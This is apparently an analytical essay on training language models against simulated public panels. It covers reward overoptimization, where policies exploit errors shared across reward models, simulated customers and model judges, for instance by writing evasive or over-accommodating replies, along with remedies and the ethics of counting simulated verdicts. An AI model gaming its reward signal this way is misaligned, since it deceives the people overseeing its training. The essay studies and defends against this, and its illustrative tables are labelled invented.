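Freedman argues that a jury of personal reward models may be harder to exploit than one pooled model. The policy has to satisfy many jurors, so exploiting a flaw in one juror's model gains it few votes. An auditor could also notice a policy that scores highly with a few jurors and badly with the rest. This depends on the jurors' models making largely independent errors, but in Freedman's pipeline the models share a language model and a set of basis rewards, and only the weights on those rewards are specific to each juror.

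An error in a basis reward can affect every juror. The table gives invented scores for three replies in the case of the ill mother.

| Reply | Does what the user asked | Protects family ties |
|---|---|---|
| A (drafts the message) | 1.5 | 0 |
| B (suggests waiting) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Evasive reply, as real panelists would judge it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Evasive reply, as the fitted model scores it | 2 | 2 |

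A panelist with weight w on the first basis and 1 − w on the second values A at 1.5w and B at 1.5(1 − w). One of these is always at least 0.75, so every real panelist prefers A or B to the evasive reply, which she values at 0.5. Every simulated panelist values the evasive reply at 2, more than either alternative. The evasive reply wins by 200 votes to none under majority vote, Borda count or instant runoff and has the highest average score, so an auditor looking for a policy that pleases only a few jurors would find nothing wrong.

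Errors in the weights, by contrast, change how a juror trades compliance against family ties, and they may well vary from juror to juror and partly cancel. A jury therefore gives some protection against badly fitted individuals, but none against a flaw in the shared scores. Freedman's pipeline also applies less pressure than training does, because its jury only chooses among a few candidates. Choosing from ten replies corresponds to a d of 1.2, which is below the peak in the best-of-n example.

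### Evidence from ensembles and votes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea on ensembles, sets of reward models whose scores the developer combines. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then built five reward models on each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them selected replies, the others rated those replies lower than it did, especially those built on a different language model.

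Combining five reward models helped, and it helped more when they were built on different language models. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the selected summaries higher than the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model selected them. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble built on one language model and 90 per cent with an ensemble built on five language models.

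Some failures persisted in every ensemble. When the researchers trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of its replies in list format rose to about 50 per cent, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human preference data. Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, and those trained on factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded the same habits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also concludes, from theory, that ensembles remove independent errors but not errors that the members share.

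Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal a shared error either, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Any set of scores would be the same if a reply's true quality were one point higher than assumed and every judge's error were one point lower. The scores alone therefore can't show whether a reply is good or whether all the judges overrate it. Settling that requires outside evidence, such as real verdicts.

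Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges' scores to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of problems and the best single judge for 7.5 per cent. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting judges by their errors each reached 10.8 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model that wrote the attempts was right only 3 per cent of the time, so the test had little power to separate the methods. Eisenstein and colleagues also found small differences between the average, the median and a penalty for disagreement.

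Voting has one advantage over averaging, which is that it limits the effect of a single juror's error. If one of 200 jurors scores a reply 1,000 points too high, the average rises by five points, but the reply gains at most one vote. Voting is no better than averaging when jurors share the same error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong answer. None of these studies tested ranked voting of the kind Freedman proposes.

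### Policies trained on simulated people and model judges

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to handle customer requests such as changing a booking. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer, and the agent earned its reward by leaving the company's database in the correct state. In one experiment, the researchers set the simulated customer's randomness to either low or high, with the low setting making its phrasing predictable. They then tested the agents with the same simulator and with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

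The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training, and earned them sooner, than the agent trained with the more varied customer. It continued to do well with DeepSeek customers, but with GPT-4.1 customers its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's scores with GPT-4.1 customers held steady or improved, and eventually passed those of the first agent.

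Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent had learned to use one simulator's habits to get hints or convenient answers. No human customers took part, so the experiment directly shows a failure to transfer only between simulators, not to people. The reward was an objective check of a database, and the simulated customer could influence it only through the conversation. But simulated panelists determine the reward itself, so a policy can exploit them more directly.

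Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. In some versions, another language model scored each prediction on how well it matched the meaning and content of the real line. In others, training directly raised the probability that the model assigned to the real line. Two human raters then compared predictions with real lines without knowing which was which.

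| Training | Average log-probability of the real line (higher is better) | How often raters preferred the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real line, without reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of the real line, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the model's lines became long and over-accommodating, with needless affirmations and irrelevant details. The researchers tried several sets of scoring instructions, and the models usually found ways to exploit them. Letting the model reason made the exploitation worse when the judge set the reward, but improved the predictions when the reward came from real lines. The comparison used only 100 conversations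 and a small, weak judge, but the result strongly favored real lines. This is a reason to fit simulated panelists to real verdicts instead of to another model's ratings of how realistic they seem.

None of these experiments trained a policy on a simulated public panel and then asked the real panel about the results. Such a study may not exist yet. The evidence that such training would go wrong is therefore indirect, though training against reward models, simulated customers and model judges has gone wrong in a similar way.

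### When some groups lose more than others

Overoptimization can affect different groups at different points in training. If the simulation predicts one group less accurately, the policy can raise that group's simulated approval by exploiting prediction errors instead of giving better replies. In the invented panel, this would probably affect the 20 family-minded panelists with short records first.

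Suppose the real gain of the other 180 panelists follows the earlier best-of-n curve, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and that of the 20 follows a curve with the same α but a β of 0.5. The 20's gain peaks at 0.5 when d = 1 and returns to zero at d = 2, where the 180's gain peaks. The panel's average gain peaks at a d of about 1.8. If a developer stopped training there, the 20 would have lost two thirds of the gain they had at d = 1. Beyond d = 2, they would be worse off than before training.

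These coefficients are invented, and none of the overoptimization studies above reports separate curves for groups of people. An organiser would have to measure the difference by collecting real verdicts from each group during training.

### Limiting the policy and varying the simulation

The standard precaution is a penalty on divergence from the starting policy. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. A larger penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, developers need to know where the gold score peaks to set the penalty well. A divergence limit that is safe for one training method may also be wrong for another, because reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n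 sampling for similar gains.

Pessimistic scoring lowers a reply's reward when the simulation is uncertain about it, for instance by subtracting the spread of the scores. For a simulated panel, the developer should fit each panelist's model several times, preferably on different language models, and subtract the spread between those versions. An error common to all the versions would still go unpenalised. Subtracting the spread between panelists instead would push the policy towards bland replies that no simulated panelist minds. In the example with basis rewards, panelists value reply A at anything from 0 to 1.5, while every simulated panelist gives the evasive reply a 2, so subtracting that spread would increase the evasive reply's lead.

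Varying the simulation has better support. Making the simulated customer more random preserved performance in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, and using different underlying language models made the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues more robust. A developer could train against twins built on two unrelated language models and reserve a third for checking. A fall in the policy's score with the third model, as happened with GPT-4.1, would give the developer an early warning for little extra work. A steady score is less reassuring, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator fitted to the same preference data as the training rewards detected less overoptimization than a language model that had not seen the data. The checking model should therefore use panel verdicts that were not used to build the others.

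### Fresh verdicts and a sealed test

The most direct remedy is to show real panelists what the policy now writes. The developer pauses training, collects verdicts on the policy's current replies, refits the simulation and continues. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a refitted reward model for each, the final gain increases by

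$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, one uninterrupted round gives a gain of 1.23, while four rounds, each covering a distance of 1, give a total gain of 4. Gao and colleagues did not test this second estimate, which is probably too optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same after each refit and that distances add up. It also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because fresh verdicts do not remove the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise in the reward model.

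Ten more hours from each panelist would yield 40,000 verdicts, enough for four rounds of 10,000. Splitting them into many small rounds would work poorly if the developer refitted the simulation to only the new verdicts each time, because the reward models in the 2022 experiments learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Refitting to the old and new verdicts together avoids this problem. Each round should include some replies sampled at random from the policy's output, to catch confident errors like the one about the evasive reply.

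The developer can also use real verdicts to decide when to stop training. Suppose the developer saves the policy at four points during training. Panelists compare each saved version's replies with the starting policy's on 250 requests, with four verdicts per request. This takes each panelist about an hour in total. The table shows invented results.

| Saved version | Simulated panelists who prefer the trained policy's reply | Real panelists who do | Of these, the 20 family-minded panelists |
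|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 57% |
| 2 | 72% | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 83% | 64% | 46% |
| 4 | 91% | 56% | 35% |

The overall figures for real panelists have a typical error of at least 1.6 percentage points. Versions 2 and 3 are therefore effectively tied, while version 4 is clearly worse. The 20 family-minded panelists contribute only about 100 verdicts per version, so their figures have a typical error of about five points. The drop from 55 to 46 per cent could be chance, but the drop from 57 to 35 is very unlikely to be. Version 2 is the sensible choice, although the simulated panel strongly favours version 4.

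Once the developer has used these verdicts to choose a version, they no longer provide an independent test of it. If the developer repeatedly adjusts training to improve the same figures, the model can also overfit to the real panel's verdicts on those 250 requests. The organiser should therefore keep a separate set of requests sealed until training is finished. Panelists then compare the final policy's replies with the starting policy's, without knowing which is which. The organiser sets the pass mark in advance, both for the whole panel and for any group whose verdicts the simulation predicts poorly. Requests used in one such test can't be reused in the next.

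## Whether a simulated verdict can count as the panel's

Suppose each of the 200 simulated panelists always output the verdict that the real person would have given. For the case of the ill mother, the simulated vote is 110 to 90 for reply A. The developer trains on that label and announces that a public panel chose reply A, although the panel has never seen the case. Whether the announcement is fair depends on what gives a panel's verdict its authority, meaning why the developer has a reason to act on it.

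The argument for the announcement has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The panel's verdicts carry authority.
2. Their authority lies in their content, that is, in which reply each panelist chose.
3. An accurate simulation reproduces that content.
4. Therefore the simulated verdicts carry the same authority.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

### How much authority there is to copy

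The panel's authority is easy to overstate. Nobody elected its members, and most people decline such invitations. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) puts acceptance rates for citizens' assemblies at about 8 to 13 per cent. The panel's verdicts may still matter, both as evidence of what the public would accept and because the organiser asked these people to decide and promised to act on the result. A simulation can also provide such evidence if it is accurate, but a promise to let 200 people decide 300 cases doesn't obviously cover 200,000 other cases.

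The premise about accuracy is false of present systems. Even a perfect model would have no single set of answers to match, because, as Brunet (2026) points out in *Identity from the Outside*, people don't reproduce their own answers exactly. Suppose 110 panelists usually choose A, 90 usually choose B, and each makes their usual choice 80 per cent of the time, roughly the figure from the earlier retest of chatbot comparisons. The real panel would then choose B about one time in eight. A perfect simulation could give those odds, but only a real vote can determine which option the panel chose.

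### Content and participation

The argument depends most on the premise that a verdict's authority comes from its content. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* gives something close to a formal version of this premise, since it counts a representative as successful if the process reaches an equivalent outcome. For many purposes this seems right. An election officer counts a ballot without asking how carefully the voter chose. And if most people would want the daughter to get reply A, she is no worse off because a model predicted their preference.

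Suppose an official fills in a ballot for a voter who stayed home, and marks the candidate she would have chosen. An honest election would discard the ballot even though it records her preference correctly. A defender of substitution can answer that elections discard such ballots only because forgers are unreliable. But the voter would still have a complaint, because she chose to stay home and the official overrode that choice.

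Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make this kind of objection to replacing research participants with language models. They reviewed sixteen papers and products that proposed or tested the idea. Fourteen mentioned speed and scale, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might fix practical faults, such as invented facts or poor coverage of minority opinion. Their deeper objection would apply even to a perfect model. Participants can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent and resist, and replacing them removes these powers or passes them to the developer.

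Greater accuracy might make the problem worse. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* argues that a representative who claims to embody exactly what the people want leaves opponents no grounds for complaint, so democracy needs a gap between people and those who speak for them. It also objects that all voters can see how a count works, but not how a language model combines opinions. This second objection has less force against a simulated panel that counts predicted verdicts by a published rule, because only the predictions are opaque.

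The criticism is most convincing against simulations of people whom nobody asked. The invented panelists did take part, and each gave 40 verdicts. How far that participation extends is still in dispute.

### A perfect twin whose owner disagrees

Suppose a panelist's twin outputs A for the case of the ill mother, and this prediction is correct because the panelist would have chosen A if the organiser had asked her that morning. Instead, the organiser shows her the twin's verdict, and she then rejects it and chooses B.

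This is possible because the verdict gave her something new to react to. She may have noticed one of her habits and disliked it, or she may resent the prediction. A defender of substitution could have the twin predict which verdict she would accept after reading it, but there may be no such verdict, because she might reject A if shown A and B if shown B.

It is hard to see how the organiser could insist on A. The defender may agree because B is the panelist's more considered view, but that reason doesn't apply if she was tired and gave B less thought than she would have given A. If she had changed an ordinary vote before the count, the organiser would have accepted the change without asking how well she had thought about it. So at least part of a verdict's authority comes from the panelist's power to give it and take it back, and she can't use that power if she never sees her twin's verdicts.

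Even a story written in favour of substitution includes such a disagreement. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, imagines citizens with "voting avatars", software agents that debate and vote for them. One citizen, Sylvia, finds that her avatar has suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars, based on dubious sources she had looked at out of curiosity. They discuss it for five minutes, which helps her work out what she thinks about immigration. The avatar could not simply have looked up her view beforehand, because she formed it partly through the discussion.

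The opposite danger is that people will believe the twin over its owner. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, imagine a clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient, Diego. If Diego disagrees with a prediction, his therapist may treat the disagreement as a symptom the model predicted instead of a reason to correct the model. An organiser could similarly dismiss a panelist's objection as a passing mood.

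### The Volitional Turing Test

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has proposed a test for twins called the Volitional Turing Test. CIP's *There will soon be millions of AI agents working on our behalf* describes an agent that models one person's preferences, goals and values and acts for her. The agent passes if she can't distinguish its choices from those she would have made.

An organiser could run a version of this test by having each panelist judge 20 new cases and write a one-sentence reason for each verdict. A month later, the panelist sees each of her verdicts and reasons beside her twin's and tries to pick out her own. Brunet's score, 1 − |2a − 1|, is suitable here, where a is the share of correct identifications. Guessing gives 1, and identifying 65 per cent correctly gives 0.7. Some pairs should show another panelist's verdict in place of the twin's. If she can't tell that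 from her own either, the test is too easy to pass.

Passing would support the premise that a simulation can reproduce content, but not the premise that content is enough. A forged signature is still a forgery even if its owner can't tell it from the real one. CIP doesn't claim that content is enough. It wants agents to be "extensions of human will, not replacements for it", and says they need a way to decide when to return ambiguous or high-stakes decisions to the person. CIP's later benchmark covers only groups, so a high score would not show that any individual's twin passes.

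### A panelist who has died or left

Suppose a panelist dies a month after judging her 40 cases, and her simulated twin remains perfectly accurate. If a verdict's authority depends only on its content, her death changes nothing, and the twin can keep her seat for as long as the developer likes.

Her 40 verdicts can reasonably stay in the record, because she gave them as a member of the panel. New verdicts from her twin are different, because she can't reconsider them and nobody can check them. The twin would have to predict what she would think after years of experiences that she never had. Brunet argues that the best possible copy would diverge from a person as she would have diverged from her earlier self, but also notes that nobody can observe the full range of ways a life might have gone. A will takes its authority from instructions the person gave, not from a prediction of what she would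 have wanted, so the practice of following wills does little to support counting the twin's verdicts as hers.

Now suppose that she resigned because she thought the company was using the panel for publicity. A perfect twin would predict that she would refuse to judge the case. If the software allows only a choice between replies A and B, it misrepresents her. If it also allows refusal, an accurate twin would refuse, and the panel would get no judgment from it. Most simulated panels force a choice, so they leave out one of the verdicts a real person can give. In both situations the seat should go to someone new, particularly since the panel is supposed to represent the public as it is now.

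### The case from scale

Advocates of virtual and augmented democracy begin by noting that few people take part without such tools. Grandi cites a vote on renovating a major square in Madrid, in which only 8 per cent of eligible voters participated, and argues that direct democracy requires citizens to form opinions on too many issues. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, suggests that personal twins could reduce this burden by combining a citizen's past choices with information about the political context.

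The invented panel's members can't judge all 200,000 cases either, so the realistic alternatives to simulating them are the developer's own staff, a model that applies written rules, or a pooled reward model. A simulated panel might follow the public's wishes better than any of these, which would be a good reason to use one. But a simulation built from strangers' public posts might do so too, and nobody would call its output the panel's verdict.

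*One Person, One Bot* (2025) offers a more promising defence. It describes AI surrogates as delegates whom people employ, much as they hire a lawyer, rather than as political clones. A lawyer can act for a client without predicting the client's every choice, because the client hired her and can instruct or dismiss her.

This suggests a better second premise, that a panel can delegate its authority to a procedure that it has approved and can inspect, correct and end. Simulated verdicts would then be made under delegated authority, like an official's decisions under a law that parliament can repeal. On this view, the simulation can make some mistakes and keep that authority, as long as the panel can actually exercise this control.

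### Advice that people ratify

Several writers would give simulations a smaller role. Ye and colleagues say a twin's recommendations should be hints for people to confirm. Jang and colleagues would use simulated debate to find arguments, not to replace citizens. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* would let AI summaries of public opinion inform political debate but not bind anyone, because the summaries' legitimacy depends on whether people endorse or reject them.

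Because 200,000 labels are too many for 200 people to ratify one at a time, the panel can ratify the procedure for producing them instead. Each panelist could first judge 50 randomly chosen new cases, which would take two and a half hours at three minutes a case. She would see her twin's verdicts on those cases only afterward, so that they don't influence hers. The panel would then vote on whether the simulation may label the rest.

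The panel has to give its approval actively. On *Habermolt*, a public website where AI agents join deliberations for their users, people can edit or withdraw anything their agent wrote, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but in one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase, which gives reason to doubt it. An organiser who counts silence as consent could therefore appear to have broad participation while having very little.

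### Consent, withdrawal and expiry

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that agreeing to the use of one's data is not the same as agreeing to be modelled. They recommend separate permissions for collecting a person's data, modelling them, simulating them, acting on their behalf and sharing the results. For the panel, these permissions might look as follows.

| The panelist permits | If she later withdraws |
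|---|---|
| Storage of her 40 verdicts | The organiser deletes them. |
| A model of her | The developer deletes her weights or prompt. The parameters she shares with others keep her influence until the next refit. |
| Use of the model's verdicts in training | The developer removes them from unused labels. A policy already trained on them keeps their effect. |
| Use by other companies or for other purposes | Contracts oblige recipients to delete their copies. |

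The consent form should say plainly that the verdicts of a panelist's twin are hard to remove from a policy trained on them. It should also rule out rebuilding her twin from similar people's data after she leaves. Bonagiri and colleagues call a model of a person built without their knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin".

Inspection has to show a panelist something she can judge, such as a list of predicted verdicts, because a weight of 0.3 on a basis reward will mean nothing to her. When she corrects a verdict, the organiser should ask whether the twin was wrong or she has changed her mind, a distinction that Habermolt doesn't record. If the twin was wrong, the developer can refit it to her old and new verdicts together. If she has changed her mind, her old verdicts on that subject should no longer count. Habermolt also applies corrections only to future contributions, so the more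 an agent has already contributed, the more errors remain. A developer should instead rerun the twin on every label not yet used.

Brunet recommends that consent to being modelled cover how long the model may be used as well as what it may be used for, and that researchers eventually destroy the interview data. A twin could expire after a year unless the panelist it models renews it by judging a few new cases. It should expire sooner if it matches her new verdicts much less closely than it matched her verdicts at the start.

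### Who sets the seats

Even if every panelist consents, someone still has to decide how much each one should count. The developer has an interest in the result, and leaving the choice to the panel is circular, because the majority would decide how much weight the minority gets. An independent organiser could set the seats and weights by a published rule, such as matching the census, and hear objections before the simulation runs.

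Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose similar safeguards for governments. People affected by a simulation should help choose its scenarios and measures before it is built, not just comment on its output. Whoever commissions it should not control its validation, and a named party should be accountable for each important choice. They would also treat a conflict between the simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. Under that rule, the judgment of the panelist who rejected her twin's verdict would override the twin's.

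### What the developer should disclose

"A public panel shaped this model" can be true and still mislead, because most readers will assume that people judged most of the cases. Suppose the invented panel spent ten extra hours per member on returned cases, as in the earlier example. An honest statement might read:

> Two hundred people gave 48,000 verdicts on about 1,800 cases. We used software to predict how they would have judged other cases. Of our 200,000 training labels, about 1,500 come from the panel's own verdicts and the rest are predictions.

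The developer should also publish:

- who recruited the panel, set its seats and weights, and paid for the work
- how well the predictions matched new verdicts, for the whole panel and for each group, beside a baseline that uses no personal records
- what the panelists consented to, how many withdrew, and whether the panel approved the use of simulated verdicts
- which kinds of case or opinion the simulation is known to handle badly
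- how a panelist or a member of the public can challenge a label, and who will answer.

The phrase "the panel chose" should appear only where real panelists judged the case. Anyone releasing a dataset should permanently mark each simulated label because, as Luo and colleagues warn, a result first treated as provisional can later become the baseline for new models. If real panelists compared the finished model with the starting one in a sealed test, the announcement should begin with that result, since it is the panel's own judgment of the model people will use.
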